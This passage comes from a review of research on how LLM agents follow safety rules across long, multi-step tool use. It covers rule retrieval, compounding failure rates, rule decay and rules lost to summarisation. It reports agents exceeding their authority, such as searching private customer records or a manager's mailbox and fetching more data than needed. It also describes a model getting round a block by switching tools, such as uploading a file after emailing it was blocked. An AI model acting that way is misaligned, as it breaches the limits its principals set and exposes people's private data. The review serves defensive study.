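A system that retrieves rules also has to choose a search query. Searching before each call, as suggested earlier, helps only if the call shows what it would send. If the email call names only a file, the search might return rules about email in general. A search based on the user's goal, such as a monthly billing report, might return rules about billing.

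The search text could instead combine the goal, the data collected so far and the proposed call, as in "To prepare a billing report, email a file with patients' names, dates of birth and diagnoses to an outside address." Like MeLLo's subquestions about facts, this description of an action states an intermediate result before the search.

Stored rules can also describe actions instead of topics. *RePolicy* (2026) groups agents' runs by operation, tool, target and boundary, and writes one policy for each group. The system uses each policy's title and a short description of its scope to choose a policy, and only then uses the detailed requirements to judge whether the action is safe.

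*SHE* (2026) stores each rule's trigger condition along with harmless exceptions. It also tells the agent not to retry a blocked action through another tool. A multi-step plan gives a model many chances to do this, such as uploading a file after a rule has blocked emailing it.

Searching at every step gives the system several chances to find a rule, and a rule found early usually stays in the prompt. In an invented example with three steps, the search finds the release rule 10% of the time at the query, 30% at the join and 90% at the email. If the searches are independent, the rule is in the prompt by the time of the email in $1-0.9\times0.7\times0.1$, or about 94%, of runs. That is only about 4 percentage points more than a single search at the email, and each extra search can also bring in rules that don't apply.

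### How small failure rates add up

Even when a rule is available at every step, the model has to follow it each time. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes test environments in which the tools don't enforce the policy. A tool that changes a booking runs whenever its inputs are in the right format, even if the written policy forbids the change. To comply, the model has to apply every relevant rule before each such call, and it gets no error message if it misses one.

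If a model complies at step $i$ with probability $c_i$ and the steps are independent, it complies throughout a plan of $n$ steps with probability

$$P=\prod_{i=1}^{n}c_i.$$

If a model has a 95% chance of complying with a safety rule at each step, and the steps are independent, its chance of complying throughout a five-step plan is $0.95^5$, or about 77%. Over 20 steps, the chance is about 36%. To comply throughout 95% of five-step plans, the model would need about 99% compliance at each step.

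If each of five steps has a 5% failure rate and failures are independent, about 77% of runs have no failures. Independence is a strong assumption, but without it the figure could fall only to 75%, which happens if no run has more than one failure. It could rise as high as 95% if failures always occur together, because a model that misunderstands the rule in a run fails at every step. Testers can find the true value only by scoring whole runs.

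The formula applies when any step alone can break a rule. When all the steps are required to cause harm, as with the query, join and email, a single refusal prevents it. If the assistant had an independent 50% chance of stopping at each of the three steps, the plan would succeed only 12.5% of the time. In practice the first two steps look routine, so most of the protection depends on the assistant refusing the last one.

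Assuming a constant rate per step is also optimistic. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, concludes that their performance declines more than proportionally as tasks get longer. It also finds that competence at each part of a task doesn't reliably make an agent safe over the whole task.

A check outside the model can limit the damage. In *Mind the GAP*, blocking forbidden calls and removing personal details from tool results reduced leaks in all six models, although the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. The hospital's email tool could block emails containing patient data that lack a valid approval number, even if the assistant tries to send them.

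### Overstepping during ordinary tasks

*Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few papers to test whole runs. Its 648 tasks involve no attacker. The agent can complete each task within its authority, but each also offers a tempting shortcut outside that authority. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email has the contact record it needs, but could also search private customer records and a manager's mailbox to improve the draft.

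These are results for six of the 13 models.

| Model | Tasks completed (%) | Runs that exceeded authority (%) | Completed without exceeding authority (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 92.5 | 60.5 | 37.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.3 | 57.1 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 91.9 | 43.4 | 52.7 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 82.5 | 23.6 | 62.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62.7 | 16.8 | 53.3 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 26.9 | 2.9 | 25.1 |

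The most capable models exceeded their authority most often, and a mid-sized model completed the most tasks within bounds. Llama-4-Maverick rarely overstepped, mostly because it did little. For 86% of the tasks, at least one run finished the job within bounds, so the tasks did not generally force the models to overstep.

These rates don't describe ordinary use. Cao and colleagues designed every task to tempt a model to overstep, and generally kept a task only if that happened in at least two of eight trial runs. Qwen3.6-35B, which overstepped most, was one of the two models used in those trials, so the selection may have raised its rate. In a manual check of 20 tasks, only 70% could be completed without overstepping.

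The most common fault was collecting too much data early in a run, so failures were not spread evenly over the steps as the simple formula assumes. For the hospital, the first query may matter more than the email. If the assistant fetches full records when it needs only ages, every later step handles data it should not have. A search for rules that begins at the email would be too late to prevent this.

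The limits on the agent came partly from professional norms that the prompt didn't state, so the results are mainly evidence about the habits these models learned in training. They don't show how much it would have helped to retrieve a written rule at the first query.

### Rules that fade or disappear in long runs

Few studies from 2026 test a rule late in a long series of tool calls. The most detailed is Gamage's *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026). In 4,416 trials with 12 models, an agent investigated a software fault. At its second turn it read a policy file with eight rules, and between turns 5 and 25 it had to write a detailed report that tested its compliance with all of them. The rules entered the prompt through a tool, much as a retrieved rule would.

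Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points 73% of the time at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16. It always obeyed a requirement to include an incident number. Two of the other three models with detailed data also obeyed prohibitions less often than requirements, while Gemma 4 31B broke almost no rules. A hospital that checked only whether its assistant added a required disclaimer could fail to notice when the assistant stopped obeying a ban.

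One possible reason is that once the model has written the required incident number in ten replies, the conversation contains ten examples for it to copy, whereas following a prohibition leaves no such examples. In Mittal's test with a demanding second task, the result was the opposite, and prohibitions held up well, so the pattern may depend on what else is in the prompt.

The amount of text in the prompt predicted failures better than the number of turns. In some trials, Gamage added descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools. In the two models also tested with neutral text of similar length, most or all of the extra failures came from the content of the descriptions rather than their length. Pan and colleagues found that the format of tool descriptions mattered more than their meaning, but they measured refusal of harmful requests, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Either way,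 an agent's prompt should probably not include descriptions of tools it doesn't need.

All eight rules in Gamage's study concerned formatting. It is unknown whether a ban on releasing records would fade as quickly, since models also have safety training that supports such a ban. But repeating the rules in time restored compliance without retraining. This supports retrieving a safety rule again shortly before each risky call, even if it is already in the prompt.

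A rule can also disappear from the prompt. When a conversation becomes too long, many systems replace its older parts with a summary. *Governance Decay* (2026) gives the example of an office assistant with a standing rule against emailing anyone outside the company. After the assistant has read many files and called many tools, the summary keeps the state of the task but omits the rule. The user then asks the assistant again to email an outside lawyer.

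A trained rule survives this because the summary doesn't change the model's weights, and a retrieved rule can return at the next search. A rule that entered the conversation only once can be lost for good. The summary could also drop the record of an approval, or keep "the doctor has approval" but omit which patient it covered. The hospital should therefore have the assistant check the approval log again before it sends anything, instead of relying on the conversation.
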